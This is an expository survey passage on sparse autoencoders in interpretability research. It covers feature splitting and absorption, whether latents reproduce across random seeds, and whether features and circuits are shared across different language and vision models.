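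A stable core of 197 latents is some evidence of natural features, but each round copied the previous core into the new SAE, so the latents only had to remain useful, not be discovered again. This is still a real test, because SAEs given a core of random directions almost stopped using it during training. A more serious problem is that the core depended on L0, which natural features should not do. Many latents carried over between rounds at an L0 setting of 160 or 320, but few did between 20 and 80.

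Supporters of parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations, claim that it avoids splitting altogether.

### Two readings of splitting

One reading is that SAEs split features because there is no natural set to find. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active. This reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, as it did for "lion". The network has no separate representation of blue squares, but the larger SAE has a latent for them. More properties produce more combinations, so a growing dictionary need not settle on a final list.

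The other reading is that concepts come in levels. "Dog" and "golden retriever" are both good concepts, and having one does not make the other an artefact. A small dictionary has room only for the general concept, and a larger one can add detail. The base64 split fits this view, because whether a string encodes readable text is a real property of the data. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues say of their own results that a split that looks strange to people does not prove that the SAE failed, because the two-valued property may not be part of the best sparse description of what the model represents.

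Levels of generality cannot explain everything that happens in large dictionaries. "Starts with L, except for lion" is not a concept at any level, and the experiment on "short" shows that the model keeps using the general feature where its latent is inactive. "Blue" is also not a more general version of "square". Absorption and the merging of independent properties are therefore artefacts of the sparsity assumption, even if some splits are faithful to the model.

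Matryoshka SAEs provide some evidence that features exist at different levels of generality, since they keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary and lose only two percentage points of explained variance. But their training forces general latents to come first, so the order of the latents alone does not show that the model's concepts are ordered the same way. Ablating a general feature can show whether the model uses it, as it did for first-letter features.

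The history of absorption favours Gao's view of how research progresses. The first SAEs were wrong in a specific way, researchers traced the error to the sparsity penalty, and a fairly simple change reduced it by about 90%. They learned much more from the failure than the single bit Wentworth predicted. However, they could see the error only because they already knew which words start with L, and a latent with the same gaps would look sound if it represented a concept nobody had labelled.

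## Retraining the same dictionary from a different random start

Some differences between dictionaries of different sizes may be harmless. A simpler test is to retrain the SAE on the same model and text, with the same design and dictionary size, changing only the random seed. A latent that represents a natural feature should reappear in every run.

### Matching latents from two runs

Two runs store their latents in unrelated orders, so researchers compare the latents' encoder and decoder directions. Overlaps between these directions are meaningful because both dictionaries describe the same model's activations and therefore share coordinates, which dictionaries for two different models would not.

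The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other run, but several latents can then have the same partner. Suppose latents A₁ and A₂ from the first run overlap with B₁ from the second by 0.9 and 0.8, and with B₂ by 0.1 and 0.2. The simple rule pairs both with B₁. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. Here it pairs A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the other pairing. In practice, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that both rules produced nearly identical sets of matches.

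The threshold for counting two latents as the same matters more. Most studies require an overlap of at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Chance can't explain such a match, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have an overlap of only about 0.14. But the threshold is loose enough that the merged "lion" latent would count as a match for a pure one.

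The measured overlap also depends on which directions researchers compare. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a 2024 forum post, argues for comparing decoder directions, because an encoder must also avoid interference from other features. For example, if one run has absorbed "starts with L" into "lion" and another has not, their "starts with L" latents can have the same decoder direction, f₁. But the first run's encoder direction would be f₁ − f₂ and the second's would be f₁, with an overlap of only 0.71.

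*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, from loose to strict:

- the average overlap between each latent and its nearest counterpart
- the share of latents whose nearest counterpart has an overlap above 0.7
- the share for which encoder and decoder directions lead to the same one-to-one partner, with both overlaps above 0.7

### How many latents reappear

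Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strictest of these measures. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42 per cent of the latents appeared in both. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

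They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given that explanation could predict with 87 per cent accuracy whether the latent would fire. The latent matched to it in another run had an overlap with it of only about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs were more interpretable on average, but anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the one for country names.

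Firing frequency explains part of the difference. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, however, many latents without a counterpart fired more often than some that had counterparts in every run.

Paulo and Belrose also warn that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed. Anyone who compares dictionaries within the collection could mistake similarities caused by the seed for features the dictionaries have in common.

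### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the reproducibility of each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction overlapped with its own by at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

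Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, more than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser measure, which ignores the encoder.

Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even though the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents.

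The two groups also fired on different kinds of text. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, or on words about peace and calmness. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanations alone.

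### Different axes in the same subspace

If a latent does not reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may describe the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the latter. They identified the subspace (a smaller set of dimensions, like a plane within ordinary space) that best contained the unstable latents from one run. It also contained most of what the unstable latents from other runs represented.

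Artificial data show how this can happen. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight present at a time. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can describe points in a plane using many different sets of axes. The runs still agreed on the plane itself much more than expected by chance.

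The reconstruction errors contained information about the true features. Suppose an input contains one feature g from the plane, and the SAE represents it with a single wrong latent ĝ but gets everything else right. The reconstruction error is then g − ĝ, and adding ĝ back gives g. Grouping the results from many inputs partly recovered the 20 features. But this required knowing how many features to look for, and building the recovered directions into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

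This artificial plane has one correct set of axes, which the SAEs fail to find. Other subspaces may have no correct set, as with the circle of weekdays that Bhalla and colleagues discuss.

The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Runs agree on this subspace, but it is so large that researchers can infer little from that agreement about which features it contains. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

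In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested a related expectation. They had expected a latent far from all others to reappear reliably, because every run would have to find it, and crowded regions to leave room for different axes. They measured crowding by averaging each latent's overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

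Contrary to what the researchers expected, a randomly chosen stable latent in SAEs for Pythia 70M was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82 per cent of the time. Firing frequency alone distinguished the two in only 61 per cent of such pairs. Combining six statistics from a single run distinguished them in 87 per cent, so a researcher can estimate which latents are stable without retraining the SAE.

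A crowded latent might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents fired. The activity of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of their matches and at most 0.03 with that of the second-best candidates, so the matches were genuine. This check covers only stable latents, so it does not refute the claim that unstable ones share a subspace. But in the artificial plane, the crowded features were the unstable ones, so the plane is probably a poor model of most instability in language models.

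### What makes runs agree

The SAE's design has a large effect on how much the runs agree. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active latents. In the 2026 version of their paper, they suggest that TopK makes training less predictable because a tiny change in the activations can switch a latent on or off. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ranking on GPT-2. JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, came in between.

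| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable design also had the worst reconstructions. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improved reconstruction but reduced stability. In an extreme case reported by Lim and colleagues, 64 per cent of the dictionary was stable with 64 active latents, but only 3 per cent was with 256. More than two-thirds of the latents in the second SAE never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16 per cent were stable.

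How similar the latents are across seeds also depends on the training goal. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's predictions instead of its activations. Different seeds then produced quite different latents. The latents were similar again when the SAEs also had to preserve the activations of later layers. Evidently, many sets of latents can support the same predictions, so usefulness for prediction is not enough to single out one set.

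More training data helps up to a point. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met the strictest measure rose steeply:

| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both overlaps also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
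| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have settled. These figures may also overstate reproducibility between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random numbers, so the runs probably shared a seed.

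Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on as many as 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, although the share of stable latents kept rising slowly. More data alone is therefore unlikely to make every latent reproducible.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If latents change with every run, other people can't check a circuit built from them, and someone has to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. They propose measuring agreement by matching latents one-to-one between runs and averaging the overlap of their decoder vectors. A TopK SAE scored about 0.97 on a small artificial dataset, with exactly as many latents as features, and 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

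Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, because the score is an average that includes partial matches. It rose with firing frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents had explanations with similar meanings only when the match was close.

The studies conflict on how SAE designs rank by consistency. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, and they attribute the lower ReLU score to a large number of rarely active latents. They also chose each design's settings to maximize consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar levels of sparsity. The ranking therefore depends on the settings and on how the score treats rarely active latents.

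Their artificial data also show that runs can disagree even when each one recovers the true features well. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the average overlap was 0.95 between each run and the true features, but only 0.77 between runs. Every feature had a good latent in each run, but the runs used their spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the overlap fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Disagreement between large dictionaries could therefore mean that they have too many latents or far too few.

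### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effects of removing each one. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li then removed a latent, separately removed its match from another run, and measured how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

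The pass rate was 12 per cent in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent in SigLIP, and 70 per cent in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or gave the second SAE random decoder directions, so chance does not explain the agreement between trained SAEs.

Li's analysis also shows why 0.7 is a weak threshold. Let c be the overlap of the decoder directions, ρ the similarity of the two latents' firing patterns, and r the strength of the second latent relative to the first. The relative squared difference between what they add to the layer is

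1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose c = 0.7 and the latents fire on exactly the same inputs, so that ρ = 1. The difference is smallest at r = 0.7, where it is still 0.51, about twice what Li's test allows at the output. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder overlaps above 0.7 failed the output test.

Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This almost never worked for latents without a close match. If the other SAE had split the latent into several parts, adding them up should have restored its effect, so splitting is probably not the main cause of the mismatch. The test does not rule out a change of axes. If one SAE uses the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane and another uses the diagonals, each diagonal latent mixes the two original quantities, and adjusting the strength of whole latents cannot separate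 them.

### A convenient description or a natural core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. This is right for a single dictionary, because a different seed will change part of the list, and one run can miss readable latents that another finds.

But the latents may not all be equally arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The SAEs could still have high readability scores, but the stable group largely disappeared. The sparsity assumption and the text were the same in both cases, so neither is enough to produce the stable latents. Those latents depend on what the network learned, which a high readability score doesn't show.

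The stable latents can also form a working dictionary. The researchers pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was slightly more readable. Some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests that these directions also describe something real in the activations.

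This supports the view that a dictionary contains a reproducible core, along with latents that often divide a real subspace arbitrarily. It also fits Gao's expectation that a core would persist. It is less certain that the core consists of natural features, because every run shares the same sparsity assumption. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same components every time, yet it did not find localized edges in photographs. Absorption and the mixed latents that appear when L0 is too low both reduce the loss, so training could produce the same errors from many different seeds.

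Most of these experiments also gave every run the same text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the latents easier to match. The stable share in GPT-2 ranged from about half to four-fifths depending on the dictionary's design, so part of the stable core may come from the method rather than the network. The evidence that a latent is natural would be stronger if the latent reappeared in both ReLU and TopK dictionaries trained on differently ordered text.

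## Looking for the same features in different models

A latent could reappear every time researchers retrain an SAE and still reflect a quirk of the one network they studied. To rule that out, they have to look for the same feature in networks that differ in random start, size, architecture or training data. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features or circuits. Experiments on it test three different claims:

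- Two models have similar overall geometry if inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's.
- They share individual features if both represent the same properties of the input.
- They share circuits if they also use those features in the same way to compute their outputs.

Similar geometry does not imply shared features. Suppose one model's activations are an exact rotated copy of another's. Every direction in one model has a counterpart in the other, including the direction for "cat plus car", so we cannot use the match to tell which directions are features. Two models with the same features may also combine them differently.

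### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim about geometry. It proposes that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a single representation of the world, even if one network learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

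*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main test, which Huh and colleagues ran on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each image and its caption, they listed the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs were on both lists. Two shared neighbours out of ten give a score of 0.2, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. The scores were higher for stronger language models.

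Researchers have also reported convergence on global measures, which compare the similarities among all the inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on these measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When activations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, even two sets of random numbers look somewhat similar. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and larger models have more pairs that could score high by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

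Their correction repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, with the captions shuffled so that they no longer match the images. The score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.2 and the real score is 0.3, the corrected score is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

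You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on distances or similar quantities. They therefore built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links the two models share. After the same correction, this agreement also generally rose with model size, but it weakened when the linked inputs had to be equally far apart in both models. So models seem to converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole space, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

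Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbour result shows much. In a set of only 1,024 pairs, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With more pairs to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly large sets.

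Agreement between text and images stayed stable as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the set's size. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap. The tendency for more capable language models to match vision models better has also weakened. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge match vision models less well than the 2024 trend predicted, although the trend partly continues on two older benchmarks.

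Agreement among language models is more relevant to their features. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities among captions of the same kind of object almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But all six learned from overlapping collections of internet text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for convergence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. These structures could be natural features in the sense that they don't depend on one model, but they could still depend on what people tend to write.

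### Matching latents between language models

Two models do not share a coordinate system, so researchers cannot match their latents by direction. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own. They then tested whether the paired latents were arranged the same way in both models.

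They used two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA keeps the main dimensions of each set of decoder directions and measures how strongly weighted combinations of them can correlate between the two sets. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and correlates the two lists. For comparison, they paired the same latents at random.

Middle layers matched best. For one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored less than 0.001. This gap resembles the result of You and colleagues, since RSA depends on distances and SVCCA allows them to stretch. Groups of latents for related concepts also matched. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Latents for countries matched well in Pythia, but in two Gemma models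 their score was not clearly above chance.

These scores describe only the pairs of latents that remained after filtering, typically about 20 per cent. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. The random control shuffles latents that passed these filters, so it shows that the pairing is meaningful but does not measure how much of either dictionary is shared. The correlations for the Gemma models also came from only 22,500 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about 22 times in that sample, although the researchers report that changing the amount of text did not drastically alter their results.

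Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, kept every latent and compared two architectures. Pythia 160M is a transformer, in which attention lets each token draw information directly from earlier ones. Mamba 130M has no attention and instead carries a running state that it updates at every token. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba, using a million tokens. They then repeated the search with smaller changes than a new architecture:

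| Pythia's latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Another SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| An SAE on a Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs with equal sparsity | Below about 0.2 |

This design helps estimate where the disagreement comes from. Retraining only the SAE lowers average agreement by 0.194 from a perfect score of 1. A new model seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and a new architecture by another 0.044. The unreliability of SAEs therefore causes more of the mismatch than any difference between the models. Agreement across architectures was 84 per cent of the agreement between two SAEs trained on a single model, which is good evidence that many latents do not depend on the details of one architecture.

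The best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, were mostly simple ones that fire on a single token, such as a prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks also produce many latents of this kind, so these matches may come from the text. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples. The experiment varied the architecture but not the tokenizer or training text, so it doesn't show what would happen with different data.

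### Translating one model's activations into another's

Model stitching tests whether a simple map can translate activations between models. Researchers run the lower layers of one model, apply the map to the output, and feed the result into the upper layers of another model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together pairs of language models of different sizes from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. The researchers trained one map in each direction, and also trained the two maps to undo each other.

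GPT-2 Small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 Medium a loss of 2.77. The lower half of Small followed by the upper half of Medium had a loss of 3.08, so Medium's upper layers could use Small's activations about as well as Small's own layers could. The result was weaker for Gemma, whose 2B and 9B models have losses of 2.52 and 2.36. Feeding the 2B model's activations to the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

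The maps can also transfer an SAE from one model to another. An SAE transferred from Gemma 2B to 9B left 21 to 42 per cent of the variance unexplained, partly because it could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But for the Pythia pair, training that started from a transferred SAE needed 30 to 50 per cent less compute to explain about 90 per cent of the variance. A steering vector that controls the answer's language transferred well for some languages and badly for others.

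To see which kinds of latents transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version and as semantic if it fired on only some. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly.

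A successful stitch shows that a simple map can recover much of one model's information from another's. It says little about which parts are natural, because a linear map carries mixtures as faithfully as features. If T is the map's matrix, then

T(cat + car) = T(cat) + T(car)

A dictionary containing the mixed direction would transfer as well as one containing "cat" and "car" separately. The difference between structural and semantic latents is more informative, because a map that fitted all the activations equally well would not produce it. But these models came from the same family and were trained on the same data, which makes them easier to stitch than unrelated models.

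### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models instead of matching separate dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) did this for three vision models with different training goals. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third, a vision transformer (ViT), learned to classify labeled images.

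The three models share 6,144 latents, but each has its own encoder and decoder. At every training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and reconstructs the activations of all three from the result. Training produced latents for colours, bolts, dogs' faces and other recognizable things. Latents encoded from a model's own activations explained 59 to 77 per cent of its variance, while those encoded from another model explained 25 to 45 per cent. The models therefore have a good deal in common, but latents encoded from one model leave most of the variance in another unexplained.

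*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models tokenize text differently, so the researchers first divided the text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models. During training, every model used the same set of active latents for a given stretch. Half of the time the models' encoders chose this set jointly, and half of the time one randomly chosen model's encoder chose it alone. The loss trained each model's latent strengths to reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three.

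The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. When each encoder selected 128 latents independently, an average of 59 were common to all four. The correlation between the strengths of corresponding latents was about 1.8 times as high as when researchers matched latents across separate SAEs after training.

But the training loss rewards agreement directly. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimizes two of their three criteria, which are whether the models use the same latents and whether the latents' strengths correlate. The third is whether the latents mean the same thing. Descriptions carried over fairly well between models, although only about 17 per cent of latents had a shared description clear enough to test. The latents' effects on the output were less similar, and scores for them had an average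 correlation of 0.48 between models.

The researchers also froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to build it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Hunyuan 1.8B, which came out after the dictionary was trained. The frozen dictionary explained as much of Hunyuan's variance as a dedicated SAE did. This is stronger evidence than the agreement among the original four models, because Hunyuan could not influence the latents. But the new encoder was trained partly to copy which latents were active for the original models, so its agreement with them is partly a result of training.

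In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) first trained linear adapters and two small shared networks to bring four models' activations for the same text close together in a common space. They then trained an SAE on that space, with 32 latents active at a time and no information about which model the activations came from.

They compared the sets of active latents using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either. Pairs of models scored between 0.59 and 0.61, while random sets would score about 0.001. With 32 latents in each set, a score of 0.6 means that 24 are the same:

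24 / (32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6

OLMo 2 7B scored 0.60 to 0.61 with the other four models, although the researchers had not used it to train the common space or the SAE. The score isn't independent confirmation, because they had trained OLMo's adapter to place each text at the average position of the other four. An SAE produces similar activations for nearby points, so if the adapter works, the active latents have to overlap, whether or not they are natural features.

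A linear adapter for OLMo worked on new text, which the training did not guarantee. Classifiers trained on the other models to detect properties such as toxicity and refusal worked almost as well on OLMo without adjustment. This is evidence that the models share the kind of geometry that stitching also finds.

Kim and colleagues had also chosen models that were easy to align. Before building the space, they tested how often a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 identified the matching text among 4,096 options, and kept the models that succeeded more than half the time. The models they kept all scored at least 90 per cent, and the rest scored 5 per cent or less. The overlap of 0.6 was therefore measured only among compatible models. The rejected models' low scores suggest that some language models are not related by a simple map, at least at the layers tested.

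A shared dictionary could contain artefacts such as absorption even if the models agreed perfectly. If several models represent both "starts with L" and "lion", the sparsity constraint favours the same merged latent in each. Training on more models does not remove an error that has the same cause in all of them.

The same problem applies to the text. If its sparse structure survives in every network, including random ones, latents may correspond even if no two networks have learned the same concept. A shared dictionary for several random networks would help measure this effect. Different tokenizers are also a useful control, because latents tied to how one tokenizer splits words would be harder to share. SharedSAE and the universal adapter improve on the studies by Lan and Wang in this respect.

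### Features that only one model seems to have

Some features may exist in only one model. Thasarathan and colleagues report that DINOv2 has features that the other two vision models lack. They also found that the most widely shared concepts tended to be the most important for reconstruction. A search for shared features could therefore recover most of what the models have in common and still miss the features specific to one of them.

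In language models, an unmatched latent is weak evidence that a feature is unique to one model. Lan and colleagues discarded most of their pairs, but they say this could mean either that the models have different features or that SAEs fail to capture the shared ones. The experiments with different seeds showed that two SAEs trained on the same model also leave many latents unmatched, even though the model's features are the same in both runs.

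Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture. Their measure also gives a low score to complex latents that respond to the same theme in different proportions, so a low score does not show that a feature is truly unique. They warn that crosscoders, which are shared dictionaries for finding differences between models, can have the same problem. A better test of uniqueness would be to train an ordinary probe for the concept on the other model. If the probe succeeds, the model contains the information even though its SAE has no matching latent.

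### The same task with different algorithms

Similar features can belong to different circuits. Wang and colleagues examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the model should predict "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head records, at each position, the token that came before. Another head then finds the position after the earlier "Harry" and copies the token there.

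Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its activations with those from an altered text to see which replacements changed its prediction. They traced the behaviour mainly to layer 17. A component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes the result into the running state one token later than expected. When "Harry" appears again, Mamba retrieves "Potter" from that state. Both models store the pair and look it up by its first member, but using different parts and at different positions. Wang and colleagues regard this as the same algorithm, though they have not measured how similar the circuits are.

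Small networks trained on arithmetic provide clearer counterexamples. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Networks often learn to place the numbers around a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that networks can use this circle in different ways. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between their positions, whose direction from the centre gives half the sum. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock, and doubling 2 gives 4. For 7 and 9, it lies towards 8 o'clock, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on the dial.

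Let θ with a subscript be a number's angle on the circle. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give each possible answer c a score of

Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when the inputs are far apart. Its extra factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.26 for 1 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the dial. A network can make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Small changes to a network's settings or random start determined which algorithm it learned, and some networks used several at once. A researcher who found the same circles in two networks could therefore wrongly assume that both networks add in the same way.

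The circles themselves can also differ. On a dial with 59 positions, multiplying every number by 2 keeps all the sums correct but changes the arrangement of the numbers around the circle. Neither arrangement is better for the task, so the random start must determine which one a model learns.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found the same thing for a wider class of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. One example is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where the rule is to do one shuffle after another. The networks consistently represented the elements as matrices whose products follow the group's rule. Most groups allow several such sets of matrices. The networks' features all came from this family, but which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied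 arbitrarily between networks.

Whether the circuits count as different also depends on how abstractly one describes them. McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that apparently different solutions to modular addition follow one common algorithm. That level of description may be enough to explain why a network gets sums right, but it is not enough to predict the effect of ablating a particular part, because the networks divide the computation among their parts differently.

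Text has few symmetries as exact as those of modular addition. Swapping "cat" and "car" throughout a large collection of text would change many of its statistics, so training pushes every model to treat the two words differently. The arithmetic results therefore give more reason to doubt that language models share circuits than to doubt that they share features.

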